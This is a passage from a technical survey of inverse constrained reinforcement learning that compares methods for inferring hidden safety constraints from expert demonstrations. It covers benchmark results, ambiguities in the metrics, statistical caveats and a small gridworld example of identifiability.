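Scobee and Sastry settled on a threshold of 0.1. By the formula above, a constraint that rules out a share q of the expected trajectories multiplies the probability of every demonstration by 1/(1 − q), so the divergence falls by −ln(1 − q). This exceeds 0.1 only if q is above 9.5%. The search therefore misses any rule that an expert unaware of it would break in fewer than about one trajectory in ten, such as the ban on the diagonal step in the 9-by-9 grid.

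Adding constraints one at a time can miss the best combination. After two rounds, though, the chosen pair rules out at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair. This guarantee weakens with more rounds but never falls below 63%.

The number of demonstrations matters more. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted trajectories matched the demonstrated ones closely, but many of the inferred constraints were false. One would expect this by chance. If 20% of trajectories cross a permitted cell, there is an 11% chance that ten demonstrations all miss it, and practically no chance that a hundred do.

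The search needs the exact transition probabilities and few enough states to go through one by one. It is also fragile, because one demonstration that breaks a true constraint removes that constraint from consideration in step 2.

### The neural version

A robot with 113 numbers in its state has no such list. Anwar and colleagues therefore replace the indicator with a neural network, $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, whose output lies between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A trajectory's score is the product of the scores of its steps, so a long trajectory can score low even if every step scores close to 1. For example, 200 steps that each score 0.99 give a trajectory score of 0.13. The cost is 1 minus the score.

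The network learns by following the gradient of the log-likelihood,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau_i)-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\hat\tau_j),$$

where the τ are N expert trajectories and the $\hat\tau$ are M trajectories from the learner's current policy. The first term raises the score of what the expert does, and the second lowers the score of what the learner does. Where the two behave alike, the terms cancel and the score stays put. The second term stands in for the gradient of log Z, which nobody could compute exactly here, and it needs only sample trajectories from a simulator.

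To keep the constraint small, Anwar and colleagues subtract a penalty from the likelihood,

$$\delta\sum_{\tau}\,|1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)|,$$

which runs over expert and learner trajectories alike. They set the weight δ to 0.5 for LapGridWorld and Half-Cheetah and 0.6 for Ant. A higher weight makes the network slower to forbid things.

Training a new policy after every change to the network would take too long, so the method makes up to ten changes per policy. After the first change, the learner's trajectories are slightly out of date. Anwar and colleagues correct for this with importance weights, which multiply each step's contribution to the second term by

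$$\omega(s,a)=\frac{\zeta_{\text{new}}(s,a)}{\zeta_{\text{old}}(s,a)}.$$

If the score of a step has dropped from 0.8 to 0.4, the step counts half as much, because a policy trained on the new scores would take it about half as often. The correction becomes unreliable when the scores have changed a lot. The method therefore uses the weights to estimate the KL divergence, in both directions, between the old policy and the one the new scores would produce. It trains a new policy as soon as either estimate passes a limit. Anwar and colleagues switched off the reweighting, the KL limit, or both in tests on Half-Cheetah, and found that the method needed both.

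The published settings differ from the derivation in two places. The derivation gives the learner a bonus for randomness, so that its behaviour follows the maximum-entropy model, but the settings list this bonus as zero. They also list the cost limit as zero, although Anwar and colleagues explain that no policy can meet a limit of exactly zero when the score never quite reaches 1.

### The benchmark's four baselines

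The benchmark by Liu and colleagues includes four algorithms. All four work in rounds and need a simulator, but they don't require the transition probabilities as input.

| Algorithm | How it revises the constraint | How the policy uses it |
|---|---|---|
| BC2L (binary classifier constraint learning) | Trains a classifier to tell expert steps from learner steps | Cost with a Lagrange multiplier |
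| GACL (generative adversarial constraint learning) | Trains a discriminator to tell them apart | Penalty added to the reward |
| MECL (maximum entropy constraint learning) | Follows the likelihood gradient above | Cost with a Lagrange multiplier |
| VICRL (variational ICRL) | Fits a probability distribution over each step's score | Cost with a Lagrange multiplier |

MECL is Anwar and colleagues' method, with policy iteration in place of PPO on the gridworlds.

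BC2L is almost the same, but it trains its network on an ordinary classification loss. The best possible classifier outputs the share of visits to a step that came from the expert. That share is 0.5 when the expert and learner visit a step equally often, so as the learner gets better at copying the expert, the scores approach 0.5 everywhere and even safe steps carry a cost of 0.5. Liu and colleagues may partly mean this when they warn that BC2L, which is independent of the maximum-entropy model, often loses the ability to identify the constraint. In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, a classifier of this kind did much worse than the other methods.

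GACL adapts generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a policy tries to fool a discriminator into taking its behaviour for the expert's. The policy maximises

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\zeta(s,a).$$

A step that scores 0.5 loses 0.7 points, one that scores 0.01 loses 4.6, and one that scores 0 would lose infinitely many. This penalty is meant to enforce a hard constraint without constrained optimisation. But a network rarely outputs exactly 0, so the penalty stays finite, and GACL has no multiplier to raise it when violations continue or lower it when the policy becomes too cautious. GACL's car left the road far more often than the other methods' cars, and Liu and colleagues attribute this poor driving to the direct penalty.

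VICRL keeps the maximum-entropy likelihood but no longer gives each step a single score. For each state and action, its network outputs two positive numbers, α and β, which define a Beta distribution over the score φ. (This β has nothing to do with the expert's β above.) The distribution has

$$\text{mean}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}.$$

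Beta(9, 1) and Beta(0.9, 0.1) both have a mean of 0.9, so a method that learns one score per step could not distinguish them. Their variances are about 0.008 and 0.045. Only 0.2% of draws from Beta(9, 1) fall below 0.5, so a step with that distribution is almost certainly allowed. With Beta(0.9, 0.1), about 8% of draws fall below 0.5, many of them close to 0, so the step is probably allowed but may be forbidden outright.

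VICRL trains the network by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\phi)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(\phi\mid\mathcal{D})\,\|\,p(\phi)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, q is the learned distribution and p(φ) is a prior, another Beta distribution that the user picks. The first term is the likelihood from before, averaged over draws of φ. The second keeps the learned distribution close to the prior unless the data justify a change. It takes the place of MECL's penalty on size and also restrains the variance. The price is that the user has to choose a prior, which matters most for steps that the data say little about.

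During policy training, the agent must satisfy the constraints that VICRL draws from these distributions. A step with a small chance of being forbidden therefore discourages the agent more often than its mean score would suggest. Liu and colleagues attribute VICRL's generally lower violation rates to this caution, although they found that none of the four was best on every task.

All four methods used the same network sizes and took their learning rates from Anwar and colleagues' work, so that none would gain from extra tuning. Those rates were chosen for the method that became MECL, though, so the comparison may slightly favour it. Later methods for soft constraints, or for reporting confidence in a learned constraint, mostly keep the same training loop.

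### Folding the multiplier into the cost

BC2L, MECL and VICRL each solve three nested problems. The outermost looks for a cost function, the middle one adjusts the Lagrange multiplier, and the innermost trains a policy. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), argue that the middle one is unnecessary. They start from

$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \min_{\pi}\ J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c),$$

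where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and J(π, f) is the expected total of f when the agent follows π. The learner looks for a cost and a multiplier under which the expert does better than every other policy, or as close to that as possible.

The cost and the multiplier appear only as the product λc. A cost of 1 with a multiplier of 3 has the same effect as a cost of 3 with a multiplier of 1. When the designer fixes the cost in advance, as in ordinary constrained reinforcement learning, the multiplier has a job to do, because something has to set the size of the penalty. When the learner is choosing the cost anyway, it can choose the right size directly:

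$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi}\ J(\pi_E,\,r-c)-J(\pi,\,r-c).$$

This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, except that the learner already knows r and infers only the correction −c.

Hugessen and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same value if the permitted cost functions form a convex cone, which here means that multiplying a permitted cost function by any non-negative number gives another permitted one. The networks in the earlier methods don't meet this condition because their costs cannot exceed 1, so the new method needs a network with no upper limit on its output.

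That freedom can make training unstable. The simplest version, IRL-Base, clips the cost to between 0 and 20 and rescales the rewards, although clipping strictly breaks the condition in the proof. A fuller version, IRL-Plus, makes three changes:

- It replaces clipping with a penalty on the squared cost of the expert's own steps, which should cost nothing if the expert obeys the constraint.
- It trains separate networks to predict future reward and future cost, since the reward stays the same throughout training while the cost keeps changing.
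- It periodically resets the last layer of some networks, so that habits from early training, when the learned cost was poor, don't persist.

With the squared penalty, the cost network minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[c]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[c]+0.1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[c^2].$$

The version of this loss printed in the paper has inconsistent signs, and the one here follows the paper's pseudocode.

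Hugessen and colleagues tested both versions on the benchmark's five robot tasks, training for 5 million steps with each of five random seeds. They divided the feasible reward by the expert's score, then summarised the result and the violation rate in four ways: the mean, the median, the mean of the middle half of runs, and the average shortfall from a target score. IRL-Plus had a significantly higher feasible reward than MECL on all four summaries and a significantly lower violation rate on three. IRL-Base also had a significantly lower violation rate than MECL on three, but its advantage in reward was not always significant. The squared penalty accounted for most of the gain from IRL-Base to IRL-Plus. The separate networks and the resets helped only when combined, and only slightly.

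The results for single tasks are less clear. On three of the five tasks, at least one version of the new method had a reward confidence interval that did not overlap with MECL's, and its violation rate was similar. On the other two, the intervals overlapped for both reward and violation rate. IRL-Plus got a higher reward than MECL on Half-Cheetah when 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrated trajectories contained violations, but the difference was significant only at 20%.

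The experiments do not show that removing the multiplier caused the improvement, because the new method also trains its policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience, while the benchmark's MECL uses PPO. Hugessen and colleagues tried to settle this by building a version of MECL on SAC. They ran it with six combinations of learning rates, and none did well across the five tasks. Either the multiplier and SAC work badly together, or that version needed more tuning. Hugessen and colleagues conclude only that inverse reinforcement learning can compete with the constrained methods.

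The stronger argument for the new method is that it needs little tuning. Hugessen and colleagues tuned only the cost network's learning rate, trying two values, and used standard settings for everything else, whereas earlier methods had many settings specific to each environment. But running three seeds took about a day and a half, while the benchmark's own algorithms took 2 to 4 hours per seed on different hardware.

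*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* describes a trial of the method on a small self-driving robot. The known reward was speed, and the hidden constraint was to stay in the right-hand lane. In simulation on a large loop of road, the method nearly doubled the time in lane compared with an agent that maximised speed alone. An agent with a hand-designed reward stayed in lane better still but hardly moved. When transferred to the physical robot without adjustment, the learned policy made a few successful turns. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also examines whether a reward can replace a constraint, which matters most when the task changes.

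### Learning from stored data

Offline methods have to work out what the expert was avoiding without running a policy in a simulator.

The 2024 method based on superior distribution correction does this with the second, suboptimal dataset in its suite. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as using the stored steps to represent a better policy, one that would earn more reward than the expert did. The "correction" in the name is a weight for each stored step. If a step makes up 1% of the dataset but would make up 3% of the better policy's behaviour, its weight is 3. No policy that obeys the constraint can earn more reward than an expert who was optimal under it, so the better policy must break the constraint somewhere. The method therefore assigns cost to steps that the better policy would take and the expert doesn't.

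Reweighting stored trajectories works only if the dataset contains the forbidden behaviour. If none of the trajectories goes near a cliff, for example, reweighting them cannot show that the cliff is off limits.

CF-KKT, an October 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues, generates the missing behaviour instead. Over three stages, it learns a function g that should be at or below zero for allowed steps and above zero for forbidden ones.

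**Learning the dynamics.** A neural network $\hat f$ learns to predict the next state from the expert's transitions alone.

**Using the expert's optimality.** Suppose a robot is running exactly at its speed limit. It could earn more by pushing harder, so reward alone cannot explain why it doesn't, and something must be pushing back. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions state this balance precisely. For each expert step, CF-KKT minimises

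$$\big\|\nabla_{s,a}\big[-r+\lambda g+\nu^{\top}(\hat f-s')\big]\big\|^2+10\max(g,0)^2+0.01(\lambda g)^2+0.1\,|g|,$$

where s′ is the next state, λ is the strength with which the constraint pushes back and ν is a weight on the dynamics. The first term is small when reward, constraint and dynamics balance. The second punishes the function for calling an expert step forbidden. The third allows the constraint to push back only when the robot is at its edge, and the last stops the function from labelling every expert step as extremely safe.

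The exact conditions link each time step to the adjacent ones. Zhang and colleagues tried these first, but the losses became infinite or undefined on two tasks and the reward collapsed on the others. The version above treats each step separately, which is more stable but only approximates the theory.

**Generating forbidden behaviour.** The method takes 24 consecutive expert steps, adds random noise to the actions, and uses the learned dynamics to predict the resulting trajectory. It keeps this trajectory if the predicted reward, including an estimate of the reward the agent could collect afterwards, is higher than the expert's. It then trains g to be clearly positive, on average, along the trajectories it kept. As in the 2024 method, the reasoning is that an optimal expert would have taken the altered trajectory if it were allowed.

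Zhang and colleagues prove this last point assuming that the expert is optimal and that the model predicts dynamics and future reward exactly. Even under these assumptions, the proof shows only that at least one of the 24 steps breaks the constraint, while training treats the whole trajectory as a possible violation. On Half-Cheetah, where the first steps of these trajectories were all permitted, this could teach the learner to forbid some permitted states.

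In the four mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared the learned map of forbidden cells with the true one by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. A perfect match gives 1. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and the 2024 method 0.425. For every method, they labelled the highest-scoring 15% of cells as forbidden, so the comparison tests how well a method locates the obstacle but hardly tests how well it estimates the obstacle's size.

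On the robot tasks, they used each learned constraint to train a policy and counted how many of 1,000 time steps broke the true constraint, averaged over ten seeds:

| Task | 2024 method | CF-KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, limited speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 97% |
| Blocked Ant | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81% |
| Blocked Hopper | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84% |
| Half-Cheetah with obstacle | 83.0 | 54.3 | 35% |
| Walker, limited speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56% |

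CF-KKT also earned more reward on Blocked Ant and Blocked Hopper. The Half-Cheetah result is weak evidence because the difference is smaller than the standard deviations across seeds (59 and 49). Still, CF-KKT did better on all five tasks, and its constraint learner did not use the 200,000 suboptimal transitions that the 2024 method used.

The 2024 method also performed poorly on a much easier problem. Zhang and colleagues specified that the constraint was a limit on x, so the method only had to estimate its value. It estimated −1.23 for Half-Cheetah and −3.99 for Ant, when the true limit was −3 for both. The Half-Cheetah estimate wrongly forbids positions between −3 and −1.23, while the Ant estimate wrongly permits positions between −3.99 and −3.

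Zhang and colleagues also compared the optimality stage alone with the benchmark's online algorithms on Blocked Half-Cheetah. It had fewer violations and higher feasible reward than BC2L and MECL, and did about as well as GACL, without running any policy in the simulator to learn the constraint. This comparison covers only one task, which has an unusually simple constraint.

### What each method needs

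| Method | Simulator | Transition probabilities | Demonstrations in the published tests | Main settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | No | Must be known exactly | 100 on the 9-by-9 grid | Stopping threshold |
| MECL | Yes | Not needed | 1 to 45 trajectories in the original version | Size penalty, multiplier, limits for early stopping |
| BC2L | Yes | Not needed | The benchmark's datasets | Multiplier, learning rates |
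| GACL | Yes | Not needed | The benchmark's datasets | Learning rates |
| VICRL | Yes | Not needed | The benchmark's datasets | Prior, multiplier, learning rates |
| IRL-Plus | Yes, for 5 million steps | Not needed | The benchmark's datasets | Learning rate of the cost network |
| 2024 offline method | No | Not needed | 50 expert trajectories plus 200,000 suboptimal transitions | Choice of suboptimal data |
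| CF-KKT | No | Learns a model from the demonstrations | 50 expert trajectories | Weights of the loss terms, noise level, length of the altered trajectories |

CF-KKT takes only 5 to 10 minutes per seed on one GPU, but it needs a reward function with a known gradient. Its loss weights also depend on the environment, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. These weights are hard to set in a real application, where the user has no known constraint to tune them against.

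## Scoring a learned constraint and reading the published results

Researchers score a learned constraint in two ways. For a policy score, they train an agent under the learned constraint, run it, and record how often it breaks the true constraint and how much reward it earns. For a constraint score, they compare the learned cost with the true cost, state by state.

Liu and colleagues rely on policy scores in their benchmark, as Anwar and colleagues did before them. For the gridworlds, the benchmark also includes maps of the learned constraints, but it does not quantify how well these match the true constraints.

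Policy scores dominate partly because constraint scores are awkward to compute for a robot. Nobody can list every state a robot might reach, so the score depends on which states the researcher samples. A neural network's costs also have no natural cut-off, so the researcher has to decide how high a cost must be before a state counts as forbidden. Some competing methods, such as SafeQIL, never produce a constraint, so only the agent's behaviour can be scored. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) compares SafeQIL with two ICRL algorithms.

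A policy score mixes errors in the constraint with errors in training or control. In the mazes built by Zhang and colleagues, agents planning with CF-KKT's learned constraint spent 9.3% of their time steps in the forbidden region of Zigzag and 8.0% in that of Disk. With the true constraint, the same planner spent 6.0% of its steps in Zigzag's forbidden region and none in Disk's. Most of the Zigzag figure may therefore come from the controller, while the Disk figure comes from the learned constraint. A policy can also match the expert's when the learned constraint is wrong, as happened in the benchmark's gridworlds.

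### How definitions change the numbers

Suppose an agent makes ten runs of 100 steps each and earns 1 point per step. Six runs are clean. In the other four, the agent enters the forbidden region after 50 steps and stays there until the end. Its feasible reward could be any of three numbers:

- 80, if each run counts up to its first violation: (6 × 100 + 4 × 50) / 10.
- 100, if only the clean runs enter the average.
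- 60, if all ten runs enter the average but the four with violations count as zero.

Averaging only the clean runs is the most misleading choice, because an agent with one clean run in ten would still score 100.

Liu and colleagues define feasible reward as the reward an agent collects before violating any constraint, which gives 80. But the captions of their results tables describe it as the reward from trajectories without violations. That could mean an average over clean runs only, which gives 100, or an average over all runs with violating runs counted as zero, which gives 60. One of their results suggests that they used the reward collected before a violation. On the Biased Pendulum, GACL broke the constraint in every run and still had a feasible reward of 0.85, whereas the two readings of the captions would make it undefined or 0.

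The violation rate is just as ambiguous. In the example, 40% of runs contain a violation, but only 20% of time steps do. If each of the four runs had violated the constraint for a single step, the rate per run would still be 40%, but the rate per step would be 0.4%. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) uses the rate per step and separately reports how often the agent reaches its goal without any violation. The table applies each paper's definitions to the example, assuming that every violating step costs 1 and that every run reaches its goal.

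| Source | Violation score | Result | Reward score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | Violations per time step | 0.2 | Reward in a version of the task that ends at the first violation | 80 |
| Liu and colleagues | Share of runs with a violation | 40% | Reward before the first violation | 80 |
| Jang and colleagues | Share of time steps in violation | 20% | Share of runs that reach the goal without a violation | 60% |
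| *ILCL* | Share of runs with a violation | 40% | Average reward over all runs | 100 |
| Zhang and colleagues, robot tasks | Violating steps per episode | 20 | Total reward | 100 |
| Papadopoulos and Vouros | Total cost per episode | 20 | Total reward | 100 |

Anwar and colleagues measure reward in an environment where a violation ends the episode, and count violations in the nominal environment, where the agent continues after a violation.

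A count of violating steps can also make a bad agent look good. If a simulated hopper falls over after 50 steps and the episode ends, it has had little time to violate the constraint. The count should be reported with the episode's length or the reward.

### Scoring the constraint itself

In a gridworld, every cell is either forbidden or permitted, so the standard scores for a yes-or-no classifier apply. For example, on a 7-by-7 map with 10 forbidden cells, a learner might mark 16 cells as forbidden, 8 of them correctly.

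| Score | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cells labelled correctly | 39/49 = 80% |
| Precision | Share of the cells marked forbidden that really are | 8/16 = 50% |
| Recall | Share of the forbidden cells that the learner marked | 8/10 = 80% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.62 |
| Overlap (intersection over union) | Cells in both sets, divided by cells in either set | 8/18 = 0.44 |
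| False positive rate | Share of the permitted cells wrongly marked forbidden | 8/39 = 21% |

Accuracy is a poor guide when few cells are forbidden. A learner that forbids nothing would mislabel only the 10 forbidden cells, so it would also be 80% accurate. Precision and recall are more useful because they distinguish over-constraining, which lowers precision, from under-constraining, which lowers recall.

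*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* is one of the few papers to report a full set of these scores. Its method, MOCI, was tested on a small grid and learned from a mixture of two types of expert, one preferring grass and the other rocks. Over 50 random seeds, it averaged a precision of 0.87, a recall of 0.96, an F1 of 0.91 and a false positive rate of 2%. The precision and the false positive rate both reflect the same errors, which are permitted cells wrongly marked as forbidden. Because permitted cells greatly outnumber forbidden ones, these errors are a small share of all permitted cells but a larger share of the cells marked as forbidden.

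The same paper compares methods on a 5-by-5 grid by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the learned and true constraint. MOCI scored 0.027, a greedy likelihood search 0.25, and Anwar and colleagues' neural method 0.36. If every cell is 0 or 1, an error of 0.36 means nine of the 25 cells are wrong. The older methods assume a single type of expert, so a grid with two types may disadvantage them.

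Zhang and colleagues use two further scores for a network that gives every state a cost. The first, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen forbidden state has a higher learned cost than a randomly chosen permitted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't use a cut-off, so it can't test whether the cut-off is any good. The second score, the admission rate, does test this. It is the share of transitions in a test dataset that the learned constraint permits, to be compared with the share that the true constraint permits.

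Their experiments show why AUC is not enough on its own. They trained one version of their constraint learner using only the generated forbidden behaviour, without the terms that use the expert's optimality. It ranked states fairly well, with the highest average AUC of the seven versions they tested (0.778), but it forbade every state on all five robot tasks, giving an admission rate of zero. On Half-Cheetah, an agent trained under this constraint had no violations but earned a total reward of −3, compared with 2,338 under the full method's constraint. The full method had a slightly lower average AUC, 0.749, but its admission rates were much closer to the true rates. They were still too low on every task, so its constraints were somewhat too strict.

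A high AUC also doesn't guarantee few violations. The full method had an AUC of 0.993 on Half-Cheetah, where the agent violated the constraint in 54 of 1,000 steps. On Blocked Hopper the AUC was only 0.602, but the agent violated the constraint in 18 steps.

### The first results of the suite

Liu and colleagues' results for their four baselines are the reference point for later work. These are the feasible rewards, as means and standard deviations:

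| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | 3,478 ± 417 | 870 ± 499 | 3,025 ± 1,365 | 3,806 ± 512 |
| Blocked Ant | 7,214 ± 993 | 11,956 ± 1,981 | 8,546 ± 1,262 | 13,670 ± 2,512 |
| Biased Pendulum | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 5.73 ± 5.60 | 1.02 ± 1.63 | 6.64 ± 4.45 |
| Blocked Walker | 28 ± 1 | 49 ± 4 | 127 ± 52 | 93 ± 94 |
| Blocked Swimmer | 578 ± 148 | 142 ± 152 | 64 ± 108 | 191 ± 155 |
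| Driving, speed limit | −19.1 ± 3.0 | −0.3 ± 11.2 | 1.0 ± 11.5 | −0.9 ± 11.8 |
| Driving, minimum gap | −17.0 ± 3.3 | 3.8 ± 11.3 | 2.2 ± 10.5 | 4.6 ± 11.7 |

And these are the shares of runs that broke the true constraint, with the published standard deviations in percentage points:

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | 0% ± 0 | 47% ± 24 | 40% ± 24 | 0% ± 0 |
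| Blocked Ant | 0% ± 0 | 0% ± 0 | 0% ± 0 | 2% ± 2 |
| Biased Pendulum | 100% ± 0 | 58% ± 23 | 73% ± 17 | 39% ± 22 |
| Blocked Walker | 0% ± 0 | 0% ± 0 | 19% ± 17 | 7% ± 7 |
| Blocked Swimmer | 42% ± 23 | 84% ± 14 | 88% ± 12 | 59% ± 23 |
| Driving, speed limit | 14% ± 9 | 33% ± 15 | 31% ± 15 | 24% ± 12 |
| Driving, minimum gap | 19% ± 11 | 33% ± 15 | 41% ± 17 | 31% ± 15 |

The two tables have to be read together. On Blocked Walker, GACL never broke the constraint, but it earned less than a quarter of MECL's reward. Its agent may have hardly walked, in which case it would not have reached the boundary three units behind it. MECL earned the most and broke the constraint in 19% of runs. Which result is better depends on how much a violation matters, which neither table measures.

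VICRL had the highest feasible reward on three of the five robot tasks, and on two of those, Half-Cheetah and Ant, it also had few violations. But GACL did far better than VICRL on Swimmer, and no method was best on every task.

Swimmer and the Biased Pendulum remained largely unsolved. On Swimmer, even the safest method broke the constraint in 42% of runs. On the Pendulum, violation rates ranged from 39% to 100%, and no method's average reward reached even the 10 points that an agent can earn by balancing the pole to the right of zero. The four methods were therefore failing at something more basic than locating the boundary precisely, perhaps keeping the pole up while the learned constraint kept changing.

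In the driving tasks, BC2L, MECL and VICRL had average rewards within a few points of each other and standard deviations of about 11, so their ranking by reward means little. GACL had the fewest violations but by far the lowest reward, because its car kept leaving the road. When Liu and colleagues imposed the speed limit and the minimum gap together, violation rates hardly changed, but rewards fell considerably. They note that the baselines failed to prevent collisions, especially under the gap constraint. Collisions do not count as violations of either planted constraint, so a low violation rate does not mean that the car drove safely.

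### How far to trust the differences

Liu and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds on the robot tasks and three on the driving tasks. Their main results table gives the number of test runs as 100, but the appendix tables, which contain the same averages, give 50. The difference matters most where the reported violation rate is zero. An agent that breaks the constraint in 5% of runs has an 8% chance of showing no violations in 50 runs, but only a 0.6% chance in 100. *ILCL* used 1,000 test trajectories for each trained policy, which takes little compute once training is over.

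More test runs cannot make up for having few seeds, however. They measure one trained agent more precisely, but another seed might have produced a very different agent. The paper's significance tests have this problem. For each seed, Liu and colleagues compared the test runs of two trained models using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired results differ consistently, and then averaged the p-values over seeds. A small p-value means that those particular trained models differ, which is weaker evidence than showing that one algorithm tends to beat another. The right comparison would have paired the two algorithms' average results for each seed, but with five pairs the test's two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.0625. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least six seeds.

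Some of the published p-values are also hard to reconcile with the results. On Blocked Walker, GACL and BC2L both had a violation rate of zero, so both should have the same p-value when compared with VICRL's 7%. The published values are 0.077 for GACL and about 0.0000001 for BC2L. On Half-Cheetah, the main table marks BC2L's violation rate as significantly higher than VICRL's, but the p-value in the appendix is 0.079.

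The standard deviations published for violation rates on the robot tasks are probably variances of single runs. If a run breaks the constraint with probability p, the variance of that yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), and the standard deviation is the square root of that. For BC2L's 47% on Half-Cheetah, the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.50, but the published figure is 0.24. Every published figure for these tasks is within 0.03 of p(1 − p). If the figures are variances of single runs, they don't measure how much the five trained models differed from each other.

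A large gap, such as VICRL's 0% against BC2L's 47% on Half-Cheetah, is still informative. Smaller differences, such as 24% against 31% on the driving task with three seeds, are not a good basis for choosing an algorithm.

### Scores of newer methods

Few later results can be compared directly with these tables. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same evaluation procedure and the same four baselines. Hugessen and colleagues' rerun of the five robot tasks, described earlier, is also a close match, although it divides rewards by the expert's score. Most papers from 2025 and 2026 change the tasks, the data or the metric.

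Papadopoulos and Vouros moved the comparison to four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and collected 40 demonstrations for each from a person using a keyboard. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate how likely a state is to come from the demonstrations. The agent learns from the ordinary reward in states that look familiar, and in other states it receives a penalty that grows as the state looks less familiar. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar step more highly than a demonstrated step from a similar state, so that a large reward is less likely to draw it away from what the person did.

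They also ran Anwar and colleagues' method and VICRL, using three seeds and 40 test episodes per method. Each cell below gives average reward, then average cost:

| Task | Human | VICRL | SafeQIL | No constraint (SAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, obstacles on the way to a goal | 11.4, 0 | 21.9, 63.0 | 5.3, 34.2 | 27.5, 49.2 |
| Point robot, boundary | 24.3, 0 | 26.3, 5.5 | 27.1, 29.3 | 58.8, 392.2 |
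| Car, buttons | 14.1, 0 | −14.1, 34.7 | −3.8, 70.1 | 19.5, 299.3 |
| Car, pushing an object | 7.5, 0 | −9.1, 55.8 | −0.6, 57.2 | 1.5, 245.4 |

VICRL did very well on the boundary task, which is most like the original robot tasks. On the obstacle task, it had a higher cost than an agent trained with no constraint. That comparison is a little unfair because the unconstrained agent in the table uses SAC, while VICRL uses PPO. Unconstrained PPO with VICRL's settings had a cost of 57.2, close to VICRL's 63.0, so the learned constraint probably had almost no effect on that task, rather than making the agent more dangerous.

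On both car tasks, VICRL and SafeQIL cut the cost sharply but ended with negative rewards. The human demonstrator completed all four tasks at zero cost with a positive reward, so the demonstrations contained a better solution than either algorithm found.

The results for Anwar and colleagues' method depended heavily on its settings. On the boundary task, its cost was 178 with one published configuration and 34 with another. Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned all the methods to improve the balance between reward and cost, which means they used the hidden cost to choose settings. A user with an unknown constraint couldn't do that, so all the scores may be somewhat optimistic.

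These costs cannot be converted into the 2023 violation rates, because an average cost of 34 could come from a few episodes with very high costs or from some violations in every episode. The tasks and the source of the demonstrations also differ.

Zhang and colleagues' Half-Cheetah task looks more comparable, since it has the same limit at −3. But CF-KKT's 54 violating steps per 1,000 could mean that about one run in twenty violated the limit at every step, or that every run violated it in about 5% of steps. The 2023 metric would be about 5% in the first case and 100% in the second. CF-KKT also learned offline, while the 2023 baselines could train in the simulator.

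In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, methods with fewer violations sometimes had lower reward or reached the goal less often. On the limited-speed Ant, CF-KKT had 97% fewer violating steps than the 2024 offline method, but its total reward was about 10% lower (1,130, down from 1,257). On the limited-speed Walker, the imitation method SMODICE had half as many violating steps as CF-KKT but a much lower reward. In the Wide maze, the imitation method IQ-Learn had violations in only 0.1% of time steps but reached the goal from only 5 of 20 starting points.

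The remaining newer results measure different things. MOCI's scores come from small grids with several kinds of expert, and *ILCL* learns rules about the order of events, which the position limits of the 2023 suite don't test. No single leaderboard ranks all these methods, and combining their published numbers into one would be misleading.

### What to report

A paper that reports the following would let readers compare its results with others:

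- The formula for each score, including whether an episode continues after a violation.
- The violation rate per run and per time step, with the total reward over all runs beside them.
- The scores of the same policy learner when given the true constraint, and when given none.
- Precision and recall where the states can be listed. For larger tasks, AUC and the admission rate, with the cut-off and the source of the test states.
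- The number of seeds, the number of test runs per seed, and each seed's result.
- How the settings were chosen, and whether the true constraint played any part in the choice.
- Who or what gave the demonstrations, how many there were, and the expert's own reward and violation rate.

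## Testing whether the true constraint can be identified

A learner can behave exactly like the expert despite inferring the wrong constraint, so a low violation rate doesn't show that the true constraint can be identified. On a very small map, one can test this by listing every constraint that fits the demonstrations.

### Eight constraints that explain one path

An agent starts at (1,1) in a 3-by-3 grid, with cells written as (column, row), and has to reach (3,1). It can move up, down, left or right, and loses 1 point per step. The true constraint forbids (2,1), the cell between start and goal.

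| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | never visited | never visited | never visited |
| Row 2 | expert's path | expert's path | expert's path |
| Row 1 | start | forbidden | goal |

The direct route takes 2 steps but crosses the forbidden cell. The best permitted route takes 4 steps (up, right twice, then down), and an optimal expert always follows it.

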